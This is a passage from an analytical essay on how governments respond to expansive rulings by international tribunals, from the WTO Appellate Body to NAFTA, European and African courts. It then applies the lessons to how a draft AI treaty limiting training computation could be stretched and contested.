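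On the other side, the *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020), by a scholar who had studied the Appellate Body for 24 years, argues that legal systems do not abolish courts for questionable decisions. US Supreme Court justices often split five to four, so reasonable people evidently disagree about what the law requires there too. The scholar disagrees with many WTO rulings but thinks the Appellate Body's achievements outweigh its mistakes.

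This is a good argument against closing the tribunal. But the same statement goes too far in saying there "never was any legitimate reason" to close it, if that means the complaints had no merit. The Appellate Body did ignore its deadline, and its reading of the rule on permissible interpretations was hard to defend. The comparison with the Supreme Court is also imperfect, because Congress can rewrite a statute after a bad ruling, while WTO members have hardly ever managed to change their rules.

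### How much interpretation explains

The crisis probably would not have happened without expansive interpretation. If the Appellate Body had treated the American view of zeroing as permissible, the United States would have won most of the zeroing cases and would not have had its best example of overreach. Bown and Keynes think the system might have survived if the Appellate Body had not ruled against American trade remedies so often. But their claim is about how often the United States lost, and losing as often on clear text might have angered the steel industry nearly as much.

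The rulings alone were clearly not enough to cause the breakdown. The European Union accepted the same ban on zeroing, as the Asian exporters did the turtle ruling. The United States itself tolerated the disputed interpretations for more than a decade before it stopped all appointments to the Appellate Body.

The Appellate Body's interpretations explain what the United States complained about and much of why the complaint has lasted in both parties. The decision to close the tribunal had more to do with repeated American losses in one politically powerful field, the lack of any practical way to reverse them, and an administration that disliked binding rulings. Since 2019, the wish to impose tariffs freely has probably become the more important reason for keeping it closed.

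## When governments overrule a tribunal, obstruct it or leave

The United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, but a government that dislikes a tribunal's reading of a treaty can also accept the reading, persuade the other parties to overrule it, or leave. Governments have done all three after rulings by other tribunals, and scholars have tried to explain why they choose one over another.

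### Why governments let judges make law

Ginsburg's *Bounded Discretion in International Judicial Lawmaking* argues that judges inevitably make some law, because no set of rules covers every case, and that governments often want them to. Negotiating every detail takes a lot of work, and some situations are too unlikely to be worth a clause. A vague term also lets each government describe the deal differently at home. A government that doesn't know which side of a future dispute it will be on may prefer to leave the point open.

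Judges may use this freedom in ways the governments dislike. Ginsburg sorts governments' possible responses using the economist Albert Hirschman's categories of exit, voice and loyalty. Exit means leaving the tribunal's jurisdiction, and loyalty means complying with an unwelcome ruling. Voice covers the responses in between, such as ignoring the ruling, getting it overruled, or pressuring the tribunal through its budget and appointments.

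According to Ginsburg, judges have more power to make law when a treaty has more parties, when the parties find it harder to amend the treaty or overrule a judgment, and when leaving costs more. Ginsburg rates several tribunals on this basis:

| Tribunal | Cost of leaving | Difficulty of amending or overruling | Freedom to make law |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Justice, where changes need unanimity | High | Very difficult | "Unlimited" |
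| WTO tribunals | High | Very difficult | Very high |
| Tribunals under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) | High | Medium | Medium |
| International Court of Justice, for countries that accept its jurisdiction in advance | Low | Difficult | Medium |

The conditions that give judges the most freedom also leave an unhappy government with few ways to object except by attacking the tribunal. Ginsburg noted that the major trading powers could informally veto candidates for the Appellate Body, but saw this as a way to keep judges within bounds, not to shut the tribunal down. Ginsburg concluded that many fears of judicial lawmaking were overblown, especially in powerful countries such as the United States. Ginsburg was right that the United States could put pressure on the Appellate Body, but that pressure did not produce rulings the US government could accept.

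### Should judges depend on the governments before them?

Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, are more pessimistic about permanent courts. They call a tribunal "dependent" if the disputing governments choose its members for a single case, and "independent" if its judges have fixed terms and governments must appear before them. In their view, because no world police force enforces international rulings, a losing government complies only if it would rather comply than lose the option of using tribunals in future.

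A ruling then has to fall within the range of outcomes that both governments prefer to continued conflict, which Posner and Yoo call the "win set". Suppose two countries disagree about compensation for a polluted river. The upstream country would rather pay up to 60 than prolong the dispute, and the downstream country would settle for as little as 20. Both will accept an award of 40. The upstream country will refuse to pay 80, even if the best reading of the treaty requires it. Arbitrators who want to be hired again have more reason to stay between 20 and 60 than judges with fixed terms do.

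Posner and Yoo tested this by comparing the WTO with the GATT, since both dealt with trade. On their five-point scale of independence, GATT panels score zero and the Appellate Body scores five, the highest of any tribunal they rated. WTO members filed 34.7 complaints a year, compared with 9.2 under the GATT. But the WTO had more members, and complaints per pair of members were about as frequent as in the GATT's last years. Losing governments complied fully in 73 percent of 41 WTO cases and 54 percent of 68 GATT cases, but the difference was not statistically significant. Posner and Yoo concluded that the more court-like system had not made compliance more likely.

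The difference of 19 percentage points may be real, but about a hundred cases are too few to establish it. Another comparison favored the WTO more clearly, since 66 percent of its complaints ended in full concessions, compared with 38 percent under the GATT. Posner and Yoo discounted this result because the WTO had opened new areas of law, and governments may have brought the easiest cases in those areas first.

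They also set aside the two main European courts, which had full compliance with about 80 percent of their rulings, because they thought Europe had a political community that the rest of the world lacked. They may be right about Europe, but of the four tribunals they rated highly independent and old enough to judge, three were effective, and they excluded all three from their stronger claim that independence makes tribunals less effective.

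In *Why States Create International Tribunals*, Helfer and Slaughter (2005) replied that governments create independent tribunals to make their own promises more believable, and then limit the judges in other ways. They call this "constrained independence". Before any ruling, governments can write precise rules, tell judges how to interpret them, exclude sensitive subjects and choose the judges. Afterward, they can reinterpret the treaty, decline to reappoint a judge, criticize the reasoning, withhold cases or leave. Helfer and Slaughter think governments deliberately make many of these controls hard to use, because a tribunal they could easily control would not make their promises more believable.

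The United States' blocking of appointments partly fits Posner and Yoo's prediction that governments will turn against a tribunal whose rulings harm their interests too much. But the Appellate Body was hardly ineffective, since WTO members used it for 24 years and most still want it back. The five-point scale also failed to capture the Appellate Body's main weakness. It awarded a point for the judges' fixed terms, but those terms lasted only four years, and any member could block a successor.

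Helfer and Slaughter were right that governments were unlikely to leave a package of agreements like the WTO. They also quoted the scholar Richard Steinberg's warning that judicial lawmaking "would not be sustainable politically" if it made a powerful member lose consistently, although he had found little sign of this in the WTO's first eight years. Two of the controls Helfer and Slaughter listed, the WTO's rules on adding obligations and on permissible interpretations, did not restrain the Appellate Body enough to satisfy the United States. Under the GATT, one government could block a ruling, but they knew of no independent tribunal that allowed this. Since 2019, a losing government at the WTO has been able to block a ruling by appealing into the void.

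### How much should a trade tribunal interpret?

Maggi and Staiger (2011) use a formal model to analyze how much of a treaty governments should leave to judges, in *The Role of Dispute Settlement Procedures in International Trade Agreements*. Staiger's lectures *Trade Agreements, Incomplete Contracts and Offshoring* (2012) explain the model step by step.

In the model, one government chooses between free trade and protection. Protection always benefits the importing country and always hurts the exporting one. The best policy for the two together is protection when the importer's gain is larger than the exporter's loss, and free trade otherwise. Negotiators can't describe every situation in advance, so they choose one of three kinds of text, each of which leaves the tribunal a different task:

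| Text | What the tribunal could do beyond enforcing clear rules |
|---|---|
| Silent, so the importer may do as it likes | Fill the gap |
| Vague, for example allowing protection if an industry suffers "substantial injury" | Interpret the term |
| Rigid, requiring free trade in every case | Modify the rule by granting exceptions |

The best choice depends on how often the tribunal would misjudge which policy is best for the two countries together. If it rarely makes mistakes, governments do best to leave the treaty silent and let the tribunal fill the gaps. If it makes somewhat more mistakes, they should write vague rules and let the tribunal interpret them. If it is often wrong, it should enforce only what is clear. In this model, it is never best to let the tribunal modify a clear rule.

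A reliable tribunal helps mainly by discouraging abuse. Suppose an importer would gain 10 from unjustified protection and spend 1 defending it in court. The importer will try it only if the tribunal has more than a 1 in 10 chance of wrongly approving it. If the chance is lower, the importer keeps to free trade and no dispute arises.

Precedent raises the stakes of a case. If winning today also decides an identical and equally important future case, the prize doubles to 20, and the importer will go to court even when the chance of a favorable mistake is only 1 in 20. But precedent also saves governments from litigating the same question twice. Staiger reports that giving a tribunal the power to set precedents is generally a bad idea unless the tribunal is poorly informed or governments care little about the future. The zeroing dispute is consistent with precedent raising the stakes, since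 each ruling affected many later duties and both sides kept fighting.

The model cannot show whether the Appellate Body interpreted too much, because there is no good measure of how often its rulings were wrong as the model defines it. The model also assumes that a tribunal tries to maximize the two countries' joint benefit, whereas the Appellate Body was supposed to apply the treaty text.

A more serious limit is that every government in the model obeys the tribunal. Suppose the exporter gains 8 from a ruling and the importer loses 5. Together they gain 3, so the ruling is right in the model. But if the importer would lose only 3 by disabling the tribunal, it may prefer to do that.

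### A simple comparison of costs

The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a government gives each possible response a single score for the harm it would cause, covering lost trade, damaged relations and political trouble at home, and then chooses the response with the lowest score.

| Situation | Accept | Overrule | Obstruct | Withdraw | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overruling is unavailable | 5 | – | 3 | 40 | Obstruct |
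| Overruling is available | 5 | 2 | 3 | 40 | Overrule |
| Other governments punish obstruction | 5 | – | 8 | 40 | Accept |
| The same, but leaving is easy | 5 | – | 8 | 1 | Withdraw |

The government dislikes the ruling equally in every row, but its response depends on its alternatives. Deterring withdrawal does not secure compliance if the government can still easily obstruct the tribunal.

A procedure for overruling a tribunal also has to work fairly often to be worth trying. Suppose a government loses 2 units by trying it and 3 by obstructing, which it can still do if the attempt fails. With a 50 percent chance of success, the expected loss from trying is 2 plus half of 3, or 3.5, so the government does better to obstruct immediately. Trying to overrule is better only if it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. The WTO's procedure for authoritative interpretations, which members have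 never used, would fall far short of that.

A government's choice also depends on how many adverse rulings it expects. Suppose accepting each one does it one unit of harm, while obstructing the tribunal does three units once and prevents all further rulings. The government will accept a ruling if it expects only one, but obstruct if it expects four. This may help explain why the United States tolerated single defeats but not a continuing series of them over trade remedies.

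Real governments don't calculate this neatly, and they combine responses, as the United States did over zeroing. Some officials may also see obstruction as a benefit in itself, as Robert Lighthizer probably did. The comparison mainly helps to identify which responses were available in a given case and roughly how much the government stood to lose from each.

### Overruling: investor protection under NAFTA

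NAFTA, which took effect between Canada, Mexico and the United States in 1994, let foreign investors sue a government before arbitrators. Article 1105 promised them "fair and equitable treatment". Some early tribunals suggested that this gave investors more protection than general international law did. Ginsburg notes that governments feared arbitrators would award damages for any government conduct they considered unfair.

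The three governments could respond through NAFTA's Free Trade Commission, a body of their own cabinet-level officials whose interpretations bound the tribunals. On July 31, 2001, the Commission stated in a note that Article 1105 required no more than the customary international standard. In 2003 the tribunal in *Loewen v. United States*, a case brought by a Canadian funeral company, followed the note and said that any contrary views in earlier awards "must be disregarded".

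The tribunal in *Pope & Talbot v. Canada* criticized the note in 2002, writing that if it had to choose, it would call the note an amendment, not an interpretation. In an opinion for another pending case, Robert Jennings, a former president of the International Court of Justice, objected that the intervention violated "the most elementary rules of due process of justice". His concern was fair, because the governments were defendants in investors' lawsuits and had just narrowed the rule the investors relied on. Ginsburg answers that governments will be reluctant to give judges any authority if the judges resist political control.

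Ginsburg attributes the success of this correction to NAFTA's small membership. It probably also helped that the winners were investors, who had no vote in the Commission, and that all three governments could expect to be sued. At the WTO, the winner is always a member and can oppose any attempt to overrule the decision. Even three governments might have deadlocked if one of them had won the case.

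Without such a procedure, overruling can take decades. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice allowed Turkey to prosecute a French officer after a collision on the high seas. Governments rejected this rule in a 1958 treaty.

### Pressure within the system: the European Court of Human Rights

In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Hirst v. United Kingdom (No. 2)* that Britain's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners broke the European Convention on Human Rights. The provision it applied requires states to hold free elections but does not expressly give individuals a right to vote. Many British politicians thought the judges had gone too far, and in February 2011 the House of Commons voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban.

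Britain then used its turn as chair of the Council of Europe, the Court's parent organization, to seek reforms. In April 2012 the member governments adopted the Brighton Declaration, which led to Protocol 15, an amendment to the Convention. The protocol added a statement to the preamble that national authorities have the primary responsibility for protecting rights and some leeway in how they do so, known as the "margin of appreciation". Every member had to ratify the protocol, and it took effect in August 2021.

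This was a mild correction. The Court had itself developed the margin of appreciation. Years before Brighton, Helfer and Slaughter described how it used the doctrine to defer to governments, so it is hard to tell how much the protocol changed later rulings. The Court kept its powers and did not abandon its decision on prisoners. Britain eventually made small changes that let some prisoners on temporary release vote, and the Council's Committee of Ministers closed the case in 2018.

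Britain had little need to obstruct the Court. The Court cannot authorize trade retaliation, so Britain could leave the ban in place for years and face only criticism and repeated adverse judgments. Leaving the Convention would have been a much larger step.

### Leaving: the World Court and the death penalty

Countries can declare in advance that they accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice over disputes with other countries that have done the same. The United States did so in 1946. In 1984 Nicaragua sued it for mining Nicaraguan harbors and supporting armed rebels.

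The United States argued that Nicaragua had never validly accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Nicaragua had signed a declaration for the Court's predecessor in 1929 but apparently never completed ratification. In November 1984 the Court held that the declaration still counted and that it could hear the case. The United States stopped taking part in January 1985 and that October gave notice that it was ending its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. The Court continued the case and ruled against the United States in June 1986.

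The United States lost little by leaving, since it stayed in the United Nations and in treaties that separately gave the Court jurisdiction. It mainly lost the ability to sue other countries under the general declarations. Ginsburg cites France as another country that left this system after an adverse decision. The American case, however, concerned the use of military force, and the effect of that subject cannot be separated from the effect of the ruling on jurisdiction, so Washington might have left even if the Court had taken an orthodox reading.

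Governments have also withdrawn from human rights treaties. In 1993 the Privy Council in London, then the highest court for several Caribbean countries, ruled in a Jamaican case that executing prisoners after years on death row was inhuman. It suggested a limit of five years, which meant that slow international appeals could now prevent an execution. Jamaica, Guyana, and Trinidad and Tobago later withdrew from a protocol that let individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. Trinidad and Tobago also left the American Convention on Human Rights in 1998.

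The UN committee had itself refused to treat long detention on death row as a violation, partly because, according to Helfer and Slaughter, it feared that governments would not comply. These governments left anyway, because they objected to the delay the committee's procedures caused, not to its reading of the treaty.

In 1999, Peru tried a more limited exit, leaving the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights while remaining a party to the American Convention. The court held that a country could leave its jurisdiction only by denouncing the convention, which Peru did not do. This supports the idea that package deals discourage exit, although it is only one case.

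### Disabling a tribunal: land seizures in Zimbabwe

The closest parallel to the Appellate Body is the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC). In November 2008, the tribunal ruled for Mike Campbell and other white farmers whose land Zimbabwe had seized. SADC's founding treaty had no detailed list of rights, but it committed members to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The tribunal relied on this commitment to hear the case, and found that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to the courts and discriminated against them because of their race.

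Zimbabwe refused to comply and challenged the tribunal's legal existence. In 2010 the region's leaders suspended the tribunal pending a review, and they did not reappoint or replace judges whose terms were ending. In 2012 they decided that a new tribunal should hear only disputes between governments, which would exclude people like Campbell.

Governments disabled the SADC Tribunal partly by leaving seats empty, as happened with the Appellate Body. But Zimbabwe needed the other SADC leaders to agree, whereas the United States could act alone. The SADC leaders also proposed a permanently weaker tribunal, while most WTO members want the Appellate Body restored. The SADC Tribunal did read a general commitment broadly, but land reform was so important to Zimbabwe's government that a ruling based on an explicit property clause might have provoked it just as much.

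### Expansive readings that governments accepted

Expansive interpretation is less dangerous than it looks from the conflicts alone. In 1963 the European Court of Justice held in *Van Gend en Loos* that people could rely on the treaty creating the European Economic Community in their own national courts. The treaty did not say so, and three of the six member governments had argued against this reading. Those governments still stayed in the Community and accepted the Court's authority. Ginsburg attributes the Court's freedom to how much members stood to lose by leaving an increasingly integrated market.

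That explanation is incomplete, because leaving the WTO also harms the country that leaves. Appointments may explain part of the difference. Posner and Yoo note that judges of the European Court also need the unanimous consent of governments. But by tradition each country has its own judge, so a government that blocked other countries' candidates could expect those countries to block its own. Judges also stay in office until their successors arrive, so blocking appointments would not empty the court.

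Governments also accepted a 1949 advisory opinion that clearly filled a gap in the UN Charter. The Charter did not say whether the United Nations could claim compensation when its staff were harmed. The International Court of Justice inferred that it could, reasoning that the organization must have the powers it needs to do its job. The General Assembly had asked for the opinion, and the answer placed little burden on most governments.

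In the 1951 *Fisheries* case, the same court let Norway measure its coastal waters from straight lines that connected outlying islands and rocks. Britain lost fishing grounds, but governments adopted the method in a 1958 treaty. Ginsburg uses the case to show how a rule from one dispute can spread when other countries find it useful. It is weaker evidence about interpretation because it concerned customary law, not a treaty term.

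These cases, the turtle ruling and the European Union's acceptance of the ban on zeroing are evidence against the claim that expansive readings usually provoke a breakdown.

### What the research on backlash finds

*Backlash Against International Courts* (Madsen, Cebulak and Wiebusch, 2018) distinguishes "pushback", which aims to change the direction of a court's rulings, from "backlash", which leads to major institutional changes or even closes the court. The Brighton reforms were mostly pushback, while the SADC leaders' decision and the American block were backlash, whatever the block's original purpose.

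Alter, Gathii and Helfer (2016) compare three African regional courts that had each angered a government. Zimbabwe succeeded against the SADC tribunal. Kenya failed to abolish the East African Court of Justice after a ruling about an election to the regional legislature, but got the court restructured. Gambia tried to limit the human rights powers of the West African court after rulings on its treatment of journalists, but the other members rejected its proposal. Alter, Gathii and Helfer attribute the different results largely to how well regional officials, civil society groups and regional parliaments mobilized to defend the courts.

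That explanation does not easily apply to the WTO, where many members supported the Appellate Body but could not overcome one member's objection. Allies can protect a tribunal only if its rules let them outvote its opponent.

Voeten (2020) looks at politics inside the objecting country and at why populist leaders in particular turn against international courts. A leader who campaigns against distant elites can make use of a ruling that protects an unpopular group or appears to override voters. This explanation fits the dispute over prisoner voting and partly fits the Trump administration's attacks on the Appellate Body. It doesn't explain why the administrations before and after Trump's also opposed appointments.

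In the cases described here, governments reacted most strongly when a ruling affected something they considered vital, such as military action, land reform or a powerful industry. What they did next depended on which responses were available and easy to carry out.

The evidence for this pattern is weak. The cases are few and involve very different courts and subjects. Scholars tend to study courts that governments have attacked, especially when the attacks were dramatic. Restraint is also hard to observe because, as Ginsburg points out, judges who fear a reaction will make less law.

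The cases are even weaker evidence about expansive interpretation itself, because the readings that governments resisted most also placed heavy burdens on them. A better test would compare rulings that burden the losing government about equally but differ in how well the treaty text supports them.

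## How an AI treaty could be stretched and how parties might respond

No binding treaty on AI appears to be in force yet, so no international tribunal has had to interpret one. The nearest candidate is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2026) describes as its own and as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

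### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that it takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so all three required member ratifications were still missing.

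According to an EU text on the website EU Monitor, the Conference of the Parties will make "specific recommendations" on how to interpret and apply the convention, and will consider amendments. It will probably not need to stretch the convention's definition of an AI system, which should cover most new systems for years. In the text published by the Council of the EU, an AI system is any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

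The convention also leaves governments a lot of freedom in how they comply, so they have little reason to fear a broad interpretation. For example, each party chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them, the EU will rely on its own AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".

Most other international efforts on AI consist of voluntary commitments or broad principles, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). The European Parliament was still calling in November for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026). Any analysis of how interpretation could cause trouble therefore has to use a treaty that nobody has signed.

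### A draft treaty with hard limits

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, wrote the most detailed published draft of an AI treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until doing so is safe. They acknowledge that governments lack the political will to sign such a treaty and call their numbers guesses.

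The draft limits how much computation developers may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Training runs of up to 10²² operations need no approval. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need advance approval, and larger runs are illegal unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception. For further training of models that existed before the treaty, the limit is 10²³. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must keep it in a monitored facility. The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient.

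Article II defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Parameters are the internal numbers that determine how a model behaves. The article's examples include fine-tuning, self-play and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and learns from the results.

Under another clause in Article II, the other parties "shall" assume that anyone who develops AI without authorization and above the limits is aiming for superintelligence. Article XII lets a party respond to such activities with sabotage, seizure of chips or, as a last resort, military strikes on data centers. A wider definition of a training run could therefore turn a lawful project into a possible target.

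Article III of the draft sets up an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council, which at first consists of only the United States and China, decides by consensus. The Technical Body proposes changes to technical definitions, and either Council member can veto its decisions. In an emergency, the Technical Body's Director-General can immediately change the computation limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them, but the draft has no rule against declaring the same emergency again after they lapse.

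The treaty is also unclear about what happens if the Council does nothing about an ordinary proposal. Under Article III the technical body "proposes" changes, which suggests that the Council must approve them. Under Article XIV it "may change" definitions subject to a veto, which suggests that a change stands unless someone objects. A similar difference separated GATT, where any one country could block the adoption of a ruling, from the WTO, where adoption was almost automatic. The difference matters less here because either power can object alone.

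The draft expressly lets one division of the technical body "interpret and clarify" which research is restricted. It contains no similar power to interpret the term "training run", so the technical body and an objecting government could disagree about whether a broader reading of the term is an interpretation of the treaty or a change to it.

There is no court to settle that argument. Under Article XI, a government that suspects a breach notifies the other side, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If this fails, the Executive Council decides by consensus, so it apparently cannot find the United States or China in breach without that country's consent.

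Other countries have no such protection. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect once the Council's members agree to it. The remaining parties can suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the treaty does not require their consent. The United States and China could bind other parties, such as France or India, to a rule those parties had not accepted. In the WTO, an amendment that changes members' rights normally binds only the members that accept it.

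### How a fixed limit loosens

A limit of 10²⁴ operations would permit more capable models every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Scher and colleagues assume, based on a 2024 study, that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 27 in three years, and a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 3.7 × 10²².

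| Years after signing | Operations needed to match a 10²⁴ run at signing | Operations at signing that would match a new 10²⁴ run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 8.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |

If the treaty had taken effect in 2025, a lawful run could have matched DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, within a year. After a little over two years, lawful runs would match what 10²⁵ operations could achieve at signing. The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. In the fifth year, a developer could match what 10²⁴ operations could achieve at signing with fewer than 10²², and nobody has to report a run that small. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone may keep outside a monitored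 facility, can perform 10²² operations in about a week.

The threefold rate is uncertain. The draft's research ban would slow the decline if it worked, though countries outside the treaty could continue the research. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the required computation about sevenfold. The 2024 figure may also be out of date. If the requirement fell tenfold a year, it would drop from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ in three years.

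Scholefield and colleagues found that other proposals for international agreements set thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and that supporters of these proposals expect the thresholds to be revised. Under one proposal, governments would meet at least once a year to revise them. The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months.

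Under the draft, the parties can lower the limit only if neither the United States nor China objects. Either country may object if its companies are doing well under the old limit. The technical body might then try to keep the treaty effective by counting more of the computation behind each model.

### Whether the stronger model's computation counts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model answers many questions, and the new model learns to imitate the answers. This is usually much cheaper than training a model from scratch to the same performance.

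Distillation is a standard technique but already a source of tension between the United States and China. In 2025, American officials and OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. Both governments would therefore see a rule about how to count distillation as a rule about Chinese AI.

Suppose a Chinese company trains a new model with 8 × 10²³ operations, using answers from an American model that existed before the treaty. Generating the answers takes another 4 × 10²³ operations. The American company used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train its model. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the new model's total depends on which operations the treaty counts.

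| What counts toward the limit | Total | Within the 10²⁴ limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the new model | 8 × 10²³ | Yes |
| The above, plus generating the answers | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| All of the above, plus training the American model | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | No, about 51 times over |

The narrowest reading fits the words best. A training run is a process that optimizes an AI's parameters, and the American model's parameters do not change when it answers questions. Article II also lists "data generation" separately, as one of the methods used in AI development, which suggests that generating data is not a training run.

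There is still a respectable argument for counting the computation used to generate the answers. In reinforcement learning and self-play, both of which the definition names, much of the computation goes into generating attempts for the model to learn from. If that computation counts, it seems odd to exclude it when a different model generates the answers. The treaty's preamble also supports counting it, because it affirms the need to prevent superintelligence, and an interpreter could rely on it much as the Appellate Body relied on the WTO's preamble in the turtle case. The narrow reading also leaves a loophole, because a company that may use no more than 10²³ operations to improve an old model may use up to 10²⁴ to train a new one on the old model's answers.

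Counting the American model's original training is much harder to justify. Any new model that learned from the American model, however small, would then break the limit. It would also be hard to know where to stop counting, because ordinary internet text now includes a lot of AI output.

The middle reading is therefore most likely to cause a serious dispute. It is probably permissible, yet China could honestly say that it had never agreed to it. Negotiators could hardly say they had no warning, because Scholefield and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers disagreed about whether computation thresholds should include later training and the computation a model uses when it runs.

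The middle reading would also make inspections more intrusive. The draft lets people keep using existing models, so inspectors mainly have to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an old one. If an old model's answers count toward another model's training, inspectors also need to know how the answers will be used. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that detecting the training of a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing something dangerous.

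Chinese officials might see this as another American attempt to hold back their country's technology. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a mostly Chinese group, criticizes export controls and "technological blockades" as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation. But the rule would burden American companies too, since they distill their own large models into smaller ones.

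### What each side could do

Suppose the technical body adopts the middle reading and the United States supports it. China can veto that reading, whereas the United States could not stop the WTO from adopting a ruling against it.

The veto might not end the dispute, however. Under Article IV, any run above 10²² operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. American inspectors could reject every large Chinese distillation run without changing a definition, and Chinese inspectors could reject American runs in return. Each government would be using a power the treaty gives it, but together they could stop all monitored training in both countries.

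Either power could also disable the technical body. The Council appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, just as the DSB appointed Appellate Body members. If one power withheld its consent, the post would presumably stay empty, and nobody could make emergency changes. The Council must also agree on the budget and on each surprise inspection of a suspected site. A power that wanted to punish the other could therefore block all of these inspections, including those of its own sites.

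Leaving is harder. Article XV lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests, so the party judges for itself whether a reading is bad enough to justify leaving. But it must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable all its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Afterward it remains exposed to sabotage or attack if others have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

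It is hard to imagine the United States or China disarming in this way because it disliked a counting rule. A great power that lost patience would more likely remain a party to the treaty but stop complying. Deterring exit does not help much if parties can still obstruct the treaty with few consequences, as the earlier comparison suggested.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues for making an AI treaty easier to leave. Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have signed a treaty limiting training computation, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. Their main reason to comply would then be to protect their reputations. Governments may change their minds about AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in other fields, so they will want a plausible way out. Finke expects them to be more likely to violate the treaty if it preserves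 too little of their sovereignty.

Finke recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, based on how long it takes to build a data center. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a facility for them. The signatories need time to leave the treaty and stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data center takes 12 months, but one developer has completed a frontier facility in about four, so Finke chose the shorter period. Four months' notice would be fairly short historically, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements.

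The logic is sensible, but the right notice period depends on the limit. Finke assumes a limit high enough to require a large modern data center, but recognizes that building time could be shorter for smaller facilities. The limit of 10²⁴ operations is far lower. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform that many, so 1,600 would take about a week. At 2025 prices those chips would cost about $50 million, and a country might be able to install them in an existing building. Four months' notice could then be too long to protect the signatories.

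A short notice period would also change how the parties argue about interpretation. China could credibly threaten to leave over a wide reading of "training run", and the United States could do the same over a narrow one. That might make both more careful, but the short notice period would leave little time to settle a dispute. WTO members did not settle theirs in the more than two years between the start of the general block on appointments and the end of appeals.

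Smaller countries have fewer choices. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a broad reading of the treaty, France could not veto it, disable the technical body or block the budget. It could comply, cheat or leave, but leaving would mean losing access to AI chips from the remaining parties. The two powers might not care much about one departure, but after several there could be too many countries outside the treaty to monitor. The World Internet Conference report calls for a system centered on the United Nations, which suggests that a council of only the United States and China would meet resistance from the start, perhaps even in China.

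### Comparing the conditions with the WTO's

| | WTO | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Can others carry on if a great power obstructs? | Largely, as the substitute appeal arrangement shows | No, if it is the United States or China |
| Can a reading take effect over a great power's objection? | Yes, through reverse consensus | Not over an American or Chinese veto |
| Likely cost of an unfavorable reading | Lost duties or trade retaliation | Lost ground in a strategic technology, and possibly an attack |
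| Time allowed for disputes | Months, and often years in practice | Days for a first reply; no deadline for a decision |
| Notice needed to leave | Six months | Twelve months, or four under Finke's proposal |

A stretched reading could do far more damage under an AI treaty than it did at the WTO. The WTO's other members went on trading under most of the same rules after the United States stopped appeals, and many of them now use arbitration instead. But if either the United States or China stopped obeying an AI treaty, the other would have little reason to keep obeying it.

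The United States tolerated disputed interpretations of WTO agreements for more than a decade, partly because no single one did it much harm. It might not be so patient with an AI treaty. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. WTO panels often took more than twice that long, so an AI treaty dispute that took as long would outlast the lead. A government that feared losing its position would probably act before anyone had settled what the treaty meant.

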